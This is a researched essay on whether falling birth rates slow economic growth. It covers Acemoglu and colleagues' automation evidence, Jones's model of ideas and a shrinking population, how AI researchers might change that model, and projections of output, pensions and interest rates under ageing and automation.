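If a scarcity of young workers leads to automation, places with low birth rates should also produce more labour-saving inventions. Acemoglu and colleagues examined foreign countries' patents in the United States and, separately, patents from American commuting zones, giving more weight to patents that later inventors cited often. Where the birth rate had been one point lower two decades earlier, the share of patents in information and communication technology was about 10 percentage points higher across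 countries and 14 points higher across commuting zones.

A more direct test used patents whose text closely matched official descriptions of tasks in many occupations, which suggests that the inventions could do those tasks. These automation patents also made up a larger share of all patents where birth rates had been lower, but the difference was generally too small to distinguish from chance. This is weak support for the theory, though a country can also automate with imported machines. Countries with lower birth rates also exported more high-technology goods.

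The researchers checked whether the productivity gains made up for the missing workers. After 50 years, a birth rate one point lower reduced the working-age population by about 16 log points. If wages make up 60 per cent of output, this alone would reduce output by about 9.6 log points (0.6 × 16). Total factor productivity, which is output not accounted for by the amounts of labour and capital used, rose by about 15 log points over the 30 years after the children reached working age, more than enough to cover the loss.

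However, total factor productivity is a residual, so it includes better machines but also better government, cheaper ways to organise work, and errors in the data. The estimates for American industries point in the same direction but are too imprecise to confirm the result.

### Soldiers and civilians

Low birth rates make a population both smaller and older, so the main results cannot show which change matters. Acemoglu and colleagues tried to separate the two using deaths in the Second World War. Civilian deaths reduced the population at all ages, while most military deaths were of young men, which left a smaller share of young workers. The team compared output per head in 31 countries in 1985, adjusting for its level in 1935.

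Four decades after the war, output per head was 9.1 log points higher for each 1 per cent of the population that died in military service. It was 3.6 log points lower for each 1 per cent that died as civilians, though this estimate could easily be due to chance. The researchers conclude that a scarcity of young workers, rather than a small population, raises productivity.

Postwar history may explain the contrast just as well. Poland lost about a sixth of its people, nearly all of them civilians, and then spent more than four decades under communist rule. Germany and Japan lost more soldiers than civilians, and West Germany and Japan rebuilt as market economies with access to American trade. With only 31 countries in the sample, a few such cases can strongly affect the result.

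A study of the First World War avoids this difficulty by comparing regions within France. Antonin Bergeaud and two colleagues found that regions that had lost more soldiers later produced more patents for labour-saving technology. This supports the link between a shortage of young men and labour-saving invention, but it does not show that those regions became richer.

### Studies that find ageing slows growth

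Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and David Powell reached a much gloomier conclusion in 2023, using data on American states from 1980 to 2010. They predicted each state's ageing from its earlier age structure, to exclude ageing caused by people moving in search of work. Their estimate implies that when the share of people aged 60 and over rises by a tenth, output per head ends the decade about 5 per cent lower than it otherwise would.

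Acemoglu and colleagues reproduced this result but found that it almost vanishes without controls for each state's mix of industries, and loses statistical significance when they exclude Alaska, Hawaii and Washington, DC. They also found that wages grew faster in commuting zones where Maestas and colleagues' method predicted more ageing.

The industry controls are reasonable, though, because a state that depends on steel or oil may do badly for reasons unrelated to age. When Acemoglu and colleagues add similar controls to their own wage model, the gain from a lower birth rate falls from 11 log points to 7. It falls to 3 when they add all their other controls, and when each area has its own trend it is too small to distinguish from zero. Their result holds up better than the one they criticise, but it also depends somewhat on the choice of controls.

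The two studies also measure different things, so both results could be right. A wave of retirements can reduce output per head within ten years, while firms may take several decades to develop and install machines in response to a shortage of young workers.

Fumio Hayashi (2025) compared countries that had already reached low birth and death rates. Acemoglu and colleagues replicated the comparison for 52 such countries from 1990 to 2020. They found that where the ratio of older to younger adults was 10 per cent higher, output per head grew about 0.35 percentage points more slowly each year. The relationship disappears when they use the change in the ratio instead of its level.

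This reply is less decisive than it looks, because the right comparison depends on which theory is true. Hayashi argues that young people do much of the research that raises productivity. If so, a country with few young people should grow slowly for as long as they remain few, and the level of the ratio is the right measure. If ageing only raises or lowers output, without a lasting effect on growth, the change in the ratio is the better measure. Acemoglu and colleagues doubt Hayashi's premise, citing evidence that young workers more often do the manual jobs that machines can replace. Comparisons of manual and skilled work cannot settle the separate question of whether fewer people also means fewer new ideas.

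Some evidence from within Japan also fits poorly with the optimistic account. Nishioka, Okubo and Tanaka (2026), in *Aging and Manufacturing*, found that ageing caused large falls in factory employment, sales and value added in Japanese municipalities between 1980 and 2010. Factories closed, and the surviving ones employed fewer people. Automation would explain the lower employment but not the lower sales. Companies may have responded to the shortage of workers by building new factories elsewhere.

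Ageing may also affect which firms exist. Inokuma and Sánchez (2025), in *From Population Growth to TFP Growth*, argue that slower population growth makes business less dynamic because it raises the share of older firms. An established firm that runs short of staff may buy a robot, but a labour shortage can also stop someone from starting a new firm.

### Fewer customers as well as fewer workers

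Smith's main theoretical objection is that people create demand for labour as well as supplying it. A furniture company invests in new machines because it expects to sell more furniture, and a smaller population buys less of it. He cites an earlier study by Acemoglu and Joshua Linn, which found that drug companies innovate more when the market for their drugs is larger.

A single country can avoid much of this problem by exporting. South Korean companies sell cars and electronics around the world, so the number of Koreans does not limit their market. Exporting helps less when the populations of most countries are shrinking at the same time.

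Comparisons between countries cannot measure such a worldwide effect, because the model's constant absorbs everything that raises or lowers growth equally in all countries. Suppose slower world population growth reduced innovation everywhere, while countries with the fewest young workers automated a little faster than the rest. The researchers would correctly find that low birth rates went with faster growth, even though the world was poorer than it would have been with more people. The paper's results cannot exclude this possibility.

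### Can the past predict the effects of fertility near one?

Most of the variation in the study comes from differences between high and moderate birth rates. In 1950, even the countries with the lowest birth rates had about 1.5 births per 100 people. In 1975, Germany's rate was about 1. Current rates are 0.63 in China, 0.60 in Japan and 0.46 in South Korea.

The model fits a straight line to the historical data, which gives absurd results if extended too far. A country with one birth per 100 people could reduce its rate by one point only by having no children at all. After 70 years, nobody of working age would be left, but the main estimate would still predict output per working-age adult about 26 per cent higher.

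Fernández-Villaverde makes a related objection in comments that Smith quotes. A country with a steady total fertility rate of 1.56 would have about 40 per cent of its original population after a century, while one with a rate of 0.75 would have only about 3.5 per cent. A statistical model might classify both as low-fertility countries, but the first would have time to adjust its schools, firms and public finances, while the second would nearly disappear.

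Some evidence suggests that the effect does not depend on starting from high birth rates. When Acemoglu and colleagues kept only countries that had completed the fall to low birth and death rates by 1990, the estimated gain was still 21 log points. But this sample has just 75 observations, and its birth rates date from 1950 and 1975, before fertility near one child per woman was common anywhere. *Global Aging and Growth* (2025) finds that the effect of ageing on growth is highly nonlinear, which is another reason not to extrapolate the estimate linearly.

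According to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, the population aged 20 to 64 in its member states stopped growing around 2025 and has only just started to decline. Much of the historical evidence therefore comes from workforces that grew more slowly than others, rather than from ones that shrank quickly. MIT's *Why falling birth rates haven’t slowed economic growth* (2026), a summary of the research, projects that China's working-age population will fall from a peak of 1 billion to around 300 million by 2100. It leaves open whether China's lead in robotics will be enough to offset the decline.

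Acemoglu and colleagues accept that their evidence does not cover such rapid change, and that technology may respond differently in future. AI is an obvious reason why it might. Their model assumes that machines replace young workers and complement older, skilled ones, which is truer of factory robots than of software that can do an accountant's job. Such software might relieve a shortage of workers of any age. But companies would have reason to adopt it even where young people are plentiful, so ageing countries would have no particular advantage.

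### Education as an alternative to births

*Low fertility may persist and could be good for the economy* (Marois and Lutz, 2026) also reaches a hopeful conclusion, but for different reasons. According to IIASA, the two demographers' research institute near Vienna, they think a population's structure matters more than its size. Parents and governments with fewer children to support can spend more on each child. If those children become better educated and more productive, and a larger share of adults work, a smaller workforce could produce as much as a larger one would have.

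Marois and Lutz also reject replacement fertility as the right target for governments. Earlier research had suggested that birth rates recover once countries become highly developed, but data up to 2023 show lower fertility in more developed countries. They recommend adapting pensions and labour markets to low fertility, and investing in education. They do not regard low birth rates as good in themselves, and Lutz says that no single level of fertility guarantees prosperity.

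Acemoglu and colleagues found little sign that better education explains the gains they measured. Across countries, lower birth rates went with slightly smaller increases in years of schooling. In local areas of the United States, a birth rate one point lower raised the share of younger adults with a college degree by about 2 percentage points, which would explain a wage increase of only 1.5 log points. These figures measure how long people studied rather than how much they learned, so they do not rule out an effect from better schools.

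Education can still soften the effect of a shrinking workforce where retiring workers left school early and their replacements have degrees, but only temporarily. In South Korea, around 70 per cent of adults aged 25 to 34 have already completed higher education, which leaves little room for another large rise in education levels. More private tutoring may add little to what the country can produce, because much of it only helps one child win a university place over another.

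### Paying for the retired

As in Japan, growth per working-age adult is not enough to fund pensions, which depend on total output. The study's estimate of total output, though imprecise, therefore matters more for pensions than the large gain per working-age adult.

The pay-as-you-go formula shows how much automation could help. Suppose 100 workers support 50 pensioners, whose pensions are half the average wage, so the contribution rate is 25 per cent. The number of workers then falls by 15 per cent, the study's estimate for a birth rate one point lower, while the number of pensioners stays the same. Pensions rise with prices but not with wages.

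| What happens to output and pay | Contribution rate |
|---|---|
| Technology does not respond, and total output and wages fall by about 9 per cent | 27.5% |
| Automation keeps total output and total wages unchanged | 25% |
| Automation keeps total output unchanged, but wages fall from 60 to 55 per cent of it | 27.3% |
| Automation keeps total wages unchanged, but pensions rise in step with the average wage | 29.4% |

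Automation can therefore fully offset the loss of workers in this example, but only if total wages do not fall and pensions do not rise with the higher wage of each remaining worker. The American data are somewhat reassuring about wages, since total earnings did not measurably fall in areas with lower birth rates. The comparison between countries measures output rather than pay, so it cannot show whether workers elsewhere received the same share of the gains.

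## Jones's model of growth with a shrinking population, and what AI changes in it

Acemoglu and colleagues left open whether a shrinking world population slows the flow of new ideas everywhere. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, modelled this question mathematically in *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022). In his main examples, income per person levels off at 1.6 to 2.7 times today's level while the population shrinks towards zero.

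The argument rests on a difference between ideas and other goods. A tractor can plough only one field at a time, but every farmer in the world can use the same crop rotation, so economists call ideas "nonrival". If a country doubles its farmers, land and tractors, the harvest doubles but each farmer is no better off. If somebody discovers a better rotation, every farmer's harvest increases, however many farmers there are. Income per person therefore depends on the total number of ideas people have found, and more people find more ideas.

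Ideas also cross borders, so a country's income depends on the total population of all the countries that produce ideas. This may be one reason Japan's output per working-age adult kept growing while its workforce shrank. Japan could use discoveries from countries whose populations were still growing, but the world as a whole would have no such outside source if its population shrank.

### Two ceilings on income

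Jones starts with a simple version in which everybody has a small chance of discovering something. Write *N* for the population and *A* for the stock of ideas, and assume that income per person is proportional to *A*. Then

growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*

where *α* is a constant. With a constant population, income grows at the same rate for ever. If the population shrinks at a rate *η*, the growth rate of ideas shrinks with it. From today's rate *g*₀ it falls to *g*₀ × exp(−*ηt*) after *t* years. All the growth still to come then adds up to *g*₀ ÷ *η*, which is a finite amount. Since growth compounds, the stock of ideas approaches a ceiling of

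*A*₀ × exp(*g*₀ ÷ *η*)

where *A*₀ is today's stock. If ideas now grow by 1 per cent a year and the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the ceiling is exp(1), or about 2.7 times today's income.

This is probably too optimistic, because ideas seem to get harder to find. In 2020 Jones, Nicholas Bloom and two colleagues estimated that doubling the density of computer chips took 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Jones therefore also uses

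growth rate of *A* = *α* × *N*^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Here *β* measures how quickly research gets harder as ideas accumulate, and *λ* is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. To find the ceiling, multiply both sides by *A*^*β*. The left side is now the speed at which *A*^*β* ÷ *β* rises. The right side starts at *g*₀ × *A*₀^*β* and shrinks at the rate *λη*, so all the future increases add up to *g*₀ × *A*₀^*β* ÷ (*λη*). Rearranging gives a ceiling of

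*A*₀ × (1 + *βg*₀ ÷ (*λη*))^(1 ÷ *β*)

With *λ* = 1, *β* = 3 and both rates at 1 per cent, this is the cube root of 4, or about 1.6 times today's income. The values *λ* = 0.75 and *β* = 2, which also fit the evidence, give 1.9 times.

The table applies Jones's formulas to three rates of population decline, with *g*₀ = 1 per cent, *λ* = 1 and, where ideas get harder to find, *β* = 3.

| Yearly fall in population | Ceiling if ideas stay equally easy to find | Years to half the gain | Ceiling if ideas get harder to find | Years to half the gain |
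|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 7.4 times | 252 | 1.9 times | 86 |
| 1% | 2.7 times | 97 | 1.6 times | 49 |
| 2% | 1.6 times | 41 | 1.4 times | 28 |

The paper gives half-way times of 85 to 133 years and about 250 years for the 1 per cent case, but its formulas produce those numbers for a decline of 0.5 per cent. A 1 per cent decline is quite plausible. If world fertility settled at 1.5 children per woman and generations were 30 years apart, the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year.

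In this model, a shrinking population causes stagnation. A constant population, even a small one, keeps finding ideas, so its income can rise without limit, although growth slows if ideas get harder to find.

Over the next century, though, the difference in income between a constant and a shrinking population is fairly modest. With *β* = 3 and a constant population, income would be 36 per cent higher than today after 50 years and 59 per cent higher after 100. With a population shrinking by 1 per cent a year, it would be 30 per cent and 43 per cent higher. Depopulation therefore lowers income by about 4 per cent after 50 years and 10 per cent after a century, and most of the slowdown comes from ideas getting harder to find. If slow growth makes voters resentful, the part caused by depopulation would build up too gradually to explain an upheaval in any particular decade.

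### Empty Planet and Expanding Cosmos

In the outcome Jones calls the "Empty Planet", after a 2019 book by Darrell Bricker and John Ibbitson, income per person stagnates and the population vanishes. In the alternative, the "Expanding Cosmos", the population and income per person both keep growing.

To see which outcome people would choose, Jones lets the adults in his model divide their time between work and raising children. They value having descendants but ignore the possibility that a child will discover something useful to strangers, so they have fewer children than would be best for everyone. Jones compares their choices with those of an imaginary planner who cares about the same families but also takes these discoveries into account.

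In Jones's main calibration, families spend an eighth of their time on children and the population shrinks by 0.5 per cent a year. The planner would choose the Expanding Cosmos, in which the population grows by 1.16 per cent a year and income per person by 0.43 per cent. But people would have to spend 46 per cent of their time having and raising children. Even if that includes education, it is a far larger change than any family policy has achieved.

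A government could in principle move towards the planner's solution at any time, for example with large subsidies for children. But if it waits too long, the planner's solution will also lead to the Empty Planet instead of the Expanding Cosmos. Knowledge keeps accumulating while the population shrinks, so knowledge per person rises, and each additional person increases the stock of ideas by a smaller proportion. Eventually the ideas that more children would bring are no longer worth the time it takes to raise them.

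In Jones's calibration this happens when productivity growth falls below about 0.1 per cent a year. His equations imply that productivity growth would take roughly 240 years to fall that far from 1 per cent, by which time the population would have fallen by 70 per cent. Once the planner too prefers a shrinking population, income rises by only another 31 per cent before it stops growing.

The trap is less robust than the ceilings. It arises only if ideas matter enough, and it depends on how people weigh consumption against having descendants. Under another common assumption about those preferences, with ideas just as important, the Expanding Cosmos disappears and the planner chooses a path to the Empty Planet from the start. Jones also judges each outcome by the welfare of a family line, but economists disagree about how to count people who would exist in only one of the outcomes.

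The model assumes that knowledge is never lost. If knowledge decayed at a steady rate, income would fall as the population shrank, which would be worse than stagnation. The economist Michael Kremer noted in 1993 that the technology of Tasmania's small population declined over thousands of years, though he thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. Jones does not present either stagnation or falling income as a forecast.

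### Could fewer people find as many ideas?

Better education can raise the number of discoveries per person, but to sustain growth in Jones's model as the population shrinks, it would have to keep raising that number without limit. Each generation starts school knowing nothing, so 16 years of education would have to produce ever more capable adults. Jones finds no sign in the data that the returns to schooling rise from one generation to the next in this way.

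Rising education has been an important source of growth, which makes its limits more of a problem. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* highlights Jones's estimate that temporary sources account for 1.7 percentage points of the 2 per cent yearly growth in the United States since the 1950s. These sources include more schooling and the movement of workers and capital to more productive uses.

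The world also wastes a lot of talent. *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* quotes Jones asking how many gifted researchers the world has missed because China and India were poor and women faced barriers. In comments on the model for the Hoover Institution, the economist Samuel Kortum argued that we barely use the ingenuity already on Earth, and that using more of it would delay the problem.

How much extra researchers would help depends on how fast the population shrinks. Suppose the world doubled the share of people who do research. If the population then shrank by 1 per cent a year, the number of researchers would be back at today's level after 69 years. The ceiling on income would rise from 1.6 to only 1.9 times today's level if ideas get harder to find, but from 2.7 to 7.4 times if they do not.

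Doubling the share of people who do research would have the same effect, whichever countries they came from. Jones's equations in effect hold that share fixed. This may be too pessimistic for the next few decades, since most workers are not researchers and the share has room to rise. But it cannot exceed 100 per cent, and it could fall if, as Smith argues, companies with fewer customers invent less. In some models of shrinking populations, people gradually leave research altogether.

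Jones also leaves out land, minerals and machinery, which would be shared among fewer people if the population shrank. Machinery probably makes little difference in the long run, because it loses 3 to 5 per cent of its value a year, which is faster than a population is likely to shrink. The omission of natural resources is a stronger objection to his model. Eden and Kuruc, in *The long run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, weigh the benefit of having more ideas against the cost of dividing a fixed supply of resources among more people. Where resources are scarce, having more land and minerals per person would offset part of the loss from having fewer ideas.

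### Lost innovation and the climate

Many people expect depopulation to help the climate. In the Kansas City Fed's *General Discussion* of demographic trends in August 2025, Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, told Jones that part of her celebrated the decline because it would be good for the environment.

*Is Less Really More?* (Budolfson, Geruso and colleagues, 2025) compares this benefit with the loss of innovation. It modifies DICE, William Nordhaus's widely used model of the economy and the climate, so that productivity grows according to Jones's equation, with *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3.1, and children and retired people consume without producing.

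They then compared two futures. In one, the population follows the UN's central projection from 2022 until 2100, after which world fertility settles at 1.66 children per woman. In the other, fertility immediately rises to 2.04 in every country where it would otherwise be lower, and the world population eventually levels off at about 13.5 billion. By 2200 the population in the second future is just over 6 billion, or 90 per cent, larger than in the first.

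| Effect of stabilising the population | 2100 | 2200 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity | about 3% higher | more than 10% higher |
| Global temperature | — | 0.08°C higher (4.25°C of warming instead of 4.17°C) |

The effect on temperature is tiny because the two populations diverge slowly. Even though fertility jumps at once, they do not differ by 10 per cent until about 2080. By then each person emits much less greenhouse gas, and most of the emissions have already happened. In a scenario with very little climate policy, the larger population adds 0.47°C of warming by 2200 but still ends up richer, as it did in all 192 variants that Budolfson and colleagues tried, including some with much greater damage from warming. If countries eventually remove carbon dioxide from the air on a large scale, a bigger population could even make the planet cooler, because more people would share the cost.

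The larger population is poorer at first, however, because the additional children need food, care and schooling for two decades before they start work. This counts against the hope that more births would relieve the political strains of the next few decades.

Because the effects come slowly, there is also less reason for alarm. Three per cent higher productivity by 2100 adds only about 0.04 percentage points to growth each year. Marginal Revolution's *How do declining fertility and climate change interact?* (2025) points out that one could read the research as an argument that falling fertility will not be a major problem for some time. That seems right for ideas and the climate, but the study does not cover wildlife or other environmental pressures, and it looks at average income rather than pensions or regions losing population.

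### When machines do the research

Jones acknowledged in 2022 that AI might keep ideas coming despite a declining population. A simple way to add this to his equation is to count machine researchers alongside human ones. If *M* machines can do everything that human researchers do, then

growth rate of *A* = *α* × (*N* + *M*)^*λ* × *A*^(−*β*)

Once *M* is much larger than *N*, it hardly matters whether the human population is growing or shrinking. The number of machines still has to rise to sustain growth, because ideas get harder to find. If the number of machines grows at a rate *m*, ideas eventually grow at *λm* ÷ *β*. With *λ* = 1 and *β* = 3, machine researchers have to increase by 3 per cent a year to sustain growth of 1 per cent. The world's human population has never grown that fast, but factories can easily increase the supply of computers much faster.

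This version takes the growth of *M* for granted, though somebody has to pay for the machines. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, assume that society spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and higher output pays for more research. They summarise the strength of this loop as

*Φ* = (*λ* ÷ *β*) × (*θ*ₗ + *θ*ₖ × *s* ÷ (1 − *s*))

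The terms *θ*ₗ and *θ*ₖ are the percentages by which 1 per cent more ideas raise the productivity of people and of machines, and *s* is the share of income that goes to the owners of capital. In the case where machines gradually take over almost every task but never quite all of them, income per person eventually grows at

*Φ* × *n* ÷ (1 − *Φ*)

where *n* is the growth rate of the population. This holds only if *Φ* is below 1, and growth then still depends on having more people. If *Φ* equals 1, a constant population is enough for steady growth. If *Φ* is above 1, growth accelerates even without population growth.

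A feedback loop that is only just strong enough to sustain growth with a constant population would fail with a shrinking one. When *Φ* is below 1, research spending eventually declines along with the number of people, and income approaches a ceiling as before. When *Φ* is above 1, the equations imply that growth continues only if it is already faster than roughly *Φη* ÷ (*Φ* − 1), where *η* is the rate of population decline. If the population shrinks by 1 per cent a year, this threshold is 2 per cent when *Φ* is 2 and 11 per cent when *Φ* is 1.1.

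Jones and Tonetti estimate that *Φ* is 0.95 if machines continue to improve as they have in American business since 1950, and 2.06 if all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. The lower estimate does not settle whether *Φ* exceeds 1, because raising capital's share of income from 36 to 38 per cent would push it past 1. The data are also rough, because Jones and Tonetti measured past automation by asking ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over and when. Their simulations assume that the population grows by 1 per cent a year, so the results do not directly show what AI would do with the shrinking population that Jones described in 2022.

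### The tasks that still need people

Jones has since become more interested in what slows AI down. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he calls AI probably the most transformative technology of the modern era, but expects most of the gains to be delayed by "weak links", tasks that hold up all the others. For example, a laboratory whose computers analyse results a thousand times faster still has to wait for somebody to run the experiment.

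Jones and Tonetti calculate what happens if machines do some tasks in unlimited amounts while the others stay as they are. Output rises to

(1 ÷ (1 − *s*))^(*σ* ÷ (1 − *σ*))

times its previous level. Here *s* is the share of total costs that went to the automated tasks, and *σ* measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. They set *σ* at 0.3, which means that it is very hard. Software is about 2 per cent of the American economy, so unlimited software would make the country less than 1 per cent richer. Unlimited machine labour for all the mental work that people now do, about a third of the economy, would raise output by less than a fifth.

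The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much AI could raise Jones's ceiling if some research tasks always needed people. The table uses *σ* = 0.3, with the population shrinking by 1 per cent a year and ideas getting harder to find as before. It covers only AI's effect on research, not the extra goods that machines could produce.

| Share of research tasks automated, by cost | Ceiling if the researchers they replace leave | Ceiling if those researchers move to the remaining tasks |
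|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6 times today's income | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 1.7 times | 2.1 times |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 4.3 times |
| 99% | 2.8 times | 12.9 times |

Automating half of research barely changes the outcome, while automating nearly all of it raises the ceiling a great deal, but only if people can move to the work machines cannot do. A ceiling remains in every row because the number of people available for the remaining tasks keeps falling. The ceiling disappears only if machines can do everything or people get better at the remaining tasks indefinitely.

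By late 2026 AI was doing a substantial part of some research. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the AI company Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models. AI research is also done mostly on computers, so it is easier to automate than research that needs field trials or patients.

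AI has also solved problems that had defeated mathematicians for decades. Andreas Maier's *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) describes an AI-generated proof from the company OpenAI of how many steps it takes to multiply very large tables of numbers. Sophie Huiberts's *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026) describes AI solutions to what she considers the two big open problems in optimisation, the mathematics of finding the best choice under constraints. These results are nonrival ideas like those in Jones's model, though a theorem about very large tables may not necessarily make any factory more productive.

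In all of these cases people had chosen the problem long before. Jones makes a similar point about computers, which can finish a huge calculation almost instantly, but people must still choose the calculation and the hypothesis it tests. Some evidence suggests that this choice is still a weak link. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two proposals for research on AI safety. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. But this was one small test in one field, and machines may not need human judgement if they can try thousands of poor ideas for each good one.

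Economists and forecasters disagree mainly about how long such weak links will last. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) takes Jones's argument as a strong reason to expect AI to have only modest effects on growth in the medium term. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that Jones does not consider how soon automation might come, and expects much faster growth as a result. The timing matters less for the Empty Planet scenario than for the next decade's budgets, because depopulation takes a century to reduce income by about a tenth. Even if AI takes 50 years to replace human researchers, it would do so before most of that loss occurred.

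In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, capital's share of income rises to 100 per cent when machines can do every task. Growth would then no longer depend on births, but there would be no wages left to fund pay-as-you-go pensions.

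## Projections that combine ageing with AI

Jones and Tonetti's simulations leave out pensions and differences between countries. *The Global Demographic Transition and Its Impact on Economic Power* (Benzell, Kotlikoff and Ye, 2026) includes both in a computer model of the world economy that runs past the end of the century.

The model groups more than 150 countries into 17 regions, a few of which, such as the United States and China, are single countries. Each region has people of every age up to 100, in three skill groups. They grow up, work and save, retire at an age fixed for their region, and live on their savings and a state pension. Births, deaths and migration follow the UN's projections, so economic changes in the model can't affect how many children people have. Savings move freely to whichever region offers the best return.

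Each region produces goods according to

output = productivity × *K*^*α* × *L*₁^*β*₁ × *L*₂^*β*₂ × *L*₃^*β*₃

where *K* is capital (machines, buildings and software) and *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the amounts of low-, middle- and high-skilled labour. The exponents add up to 1, and each equals the share of output that goes to that group as income. Automation means a higher *α*. In the United States *α* was 0.34 in 2017, so losing 10 per cent of all workers would reduce output by 6.7 per cent if the amount of capital stayed the same. If *α* rose to 0.60, the same loss would cost only 4.1 per cent, but the owners of capital would receive 60 per cent of all income.

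Each year, every region uses either its 2017 technology or a more automated one, whichever produces more. The automated technology has the greatest advantage where labour is expensive.

### What lower birth rates do to output and taxes

Benzell and colleagues ran the model with the UN's 2017 population forecast and its much lower 2024 forecast. They also ran it with the UN's low scenario, which is close to Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick's forecast. The table shows the results for 2100, with output in 2017 dollars.

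| In 2100 | 2017 forecast | 2024 forecast | 2024 low scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| World population | 10.4 billion | 9.7 billion | 6.7 billion |
| World output | $852 trillion | $768 trillion | $520 trillion |
| China's share of output | 25.6% | 14.9% | 11.3% |
| US share of output | 11.2% | 14.4% | 16.5% |
| US payroll tax for pensions | 27.7% | 28.2% | 35.3% |

World output is 10 per cent lower with the newer forecast, and another third lower in the low scenario. Nearly all of the loss comes from fewer workers, and output per person in the low scenario is within about 1 per cent of its level in the central one. But the model sets productivity growth in advance, so it leaves out the loss of new ideas that Jones expects from a smaller population.

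As in Budolfson and colleagues' model, lower fertility helps at first. Output per person in 2050 is 9.5 per cent higher in the low-fertility scenario, but the drawbacks appear in the second half of the century.

China loses most from the revision. Its projected population in 2100 fell from about 1.03 billion to 635 million between the two forecasts, and its projected output almost halved. The United States gains, even though the UN also lowered its forecast of the American birth rate, because the newer forecast assumes roughly twice as much immigration. With no net immigration after 2025, the American share of world output in 2100 would be 9.2 per cent instead of 14.4, and the payroll tax would be 33.9 per cent.

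The revision has much less effect on the world's pension costs. The average payroll tax rises from 13 per cent in 2017 to 24 per cent in 2100 under the old forecast and 25 per cent under the new one. China is again the exception, with its rate rising from 11 per cent to 28 per cent under the old forecast and 38 per cent under the new one.

These rates assume that governments keep today's promises. The model holds the average pension at a constant fraction of income per head and never raises the retirement age, but real governments have done otherwise. When Benzell and colleagues instead used official projections of pension spending, which assume less generous pensions, the world rate in 2100 was just under 20 per cent.

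### Automation at four and ten times the recent pace

In the results so far, capital's share of income rises about as fast as it did in the United States between 1980 and 2017. In two further scenarios, the share rises roughly four times and ten times as fast until 2050, then stays constant. The figures below all use the 2024 population forecast.

| | Recent pace | 4 times faster | 10 times faster |
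|---|---|---|---|
| Capital's share of US income from 2050 | 37% | 44% | 60% |
| World output in 2100 | $768 trillion | $816 trillion | $942 trillion |
| US share of output in 2100 | 14.4% | 16.7% | 25.3% |
| China's share in 2100 | 14.9% | 16.0% | 16.9% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa's share in 2100 | 3.9% | 3.3% | 2.4% |

The paper's conclusion gives the American share in the fastest scenario as 26.7 per cent, but its tables list that figure for 2050.

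In the model, the fastest automation adds 23 per cent to world output by 2100, which more than makes up for the 10 per cent lost to lower births. It adds only 16 per cent with the younger population in the 2017 forecast, so automation raises output more when the population is older. Acemoglu and colleagues also found that countries short of young workers gain more from machines, but the result here follows from the model's assumptions rather than from data.

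The gains take a long time to spread. In 2050 world output is only 2 per cent higher than with slow automation, because investors mostly move capital from the rest of the world to the United States and other early adopters. China does not switch until 2042 because its labour is still cheap, and its output in 2050 is 17 per cent lower than it would have been. Sub-Saharan Africa never switches. In 2100 it has a quarter of the world's people but produces less than a fortieth of world output.

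These national shares depend heavily on the economists' assumptions. They assumed American productivity would still be about a third higher than China's in 2100, and in their model capital flows to wherever productivity is highest. The prediction that countries with cheap labour will automate late already fits China badly. According to the International Federation of Robotics, China installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, though its wages are far below American ones. The model also treats AI as one more kind of equipment, which leaves out the possibility that AI speeds up productivity growth by doing research.

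Automation also reverses the model's forecast for interest rates. Without it, the return on capital falls from 5.9 per cent in 2017 to 1.6 per cent in 2100, because an ageing world has many savers and few workers to equip. (Auclert and colleagues expect the return to rise.) With the fastest automation, companies need so much capital that the return is 7.4 per cent in 2050. Higher rates would hurt governments with large debts. Each additional percentage point of interest would eventually cost Japan's government more than 2 per cent of output a year.

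### What economists and forecasters expect

The model shows what would follow from a given pace of automation but does not estimate how likely that pace is. For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), Karger, Kuusela and colleagues asked 69 economists, 52 people who work on AI in industry or policy, 38 forecasters with excellent records ("superforecasters") and 401 members of the public about the future of the American economy. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026.

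Each participant gave an overall forecast and then separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory. The economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance on average. The table shows the median answers.

| | Yearly growth, 2045–49, overall | Yearly growth, rapid AI | Participation in 2050, overall | Participation, rapid AI |
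|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one, now about 62 per cent. The researchers summarise the rapid scenario as growth of around 4 per cent, similar to that of the 1950s and 1960s. Growth per person would be higher than it was then, because the population was growing much faster in those decades.

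Even with slow AI progress, the economists expect participation to fall to 59.2 per cent by 2050, mainly because the population is ageing. The remaining 4.2 points of the seven-point fall, or about 11 million people, are therefore due to AI. They round this down to "roughly half" and 10 million because a world with rapid AI might also differ from one with slow AI in other ways.

The medians do not show how uncertain the forecasts are. The researchers combined the economists' ranges for the rapid scenario and got a plausible range of 45 to 65 per cent for participation in 2050. Most of the disagreement was about how very capable AI would affect the economy rather than how soon it would arrive.

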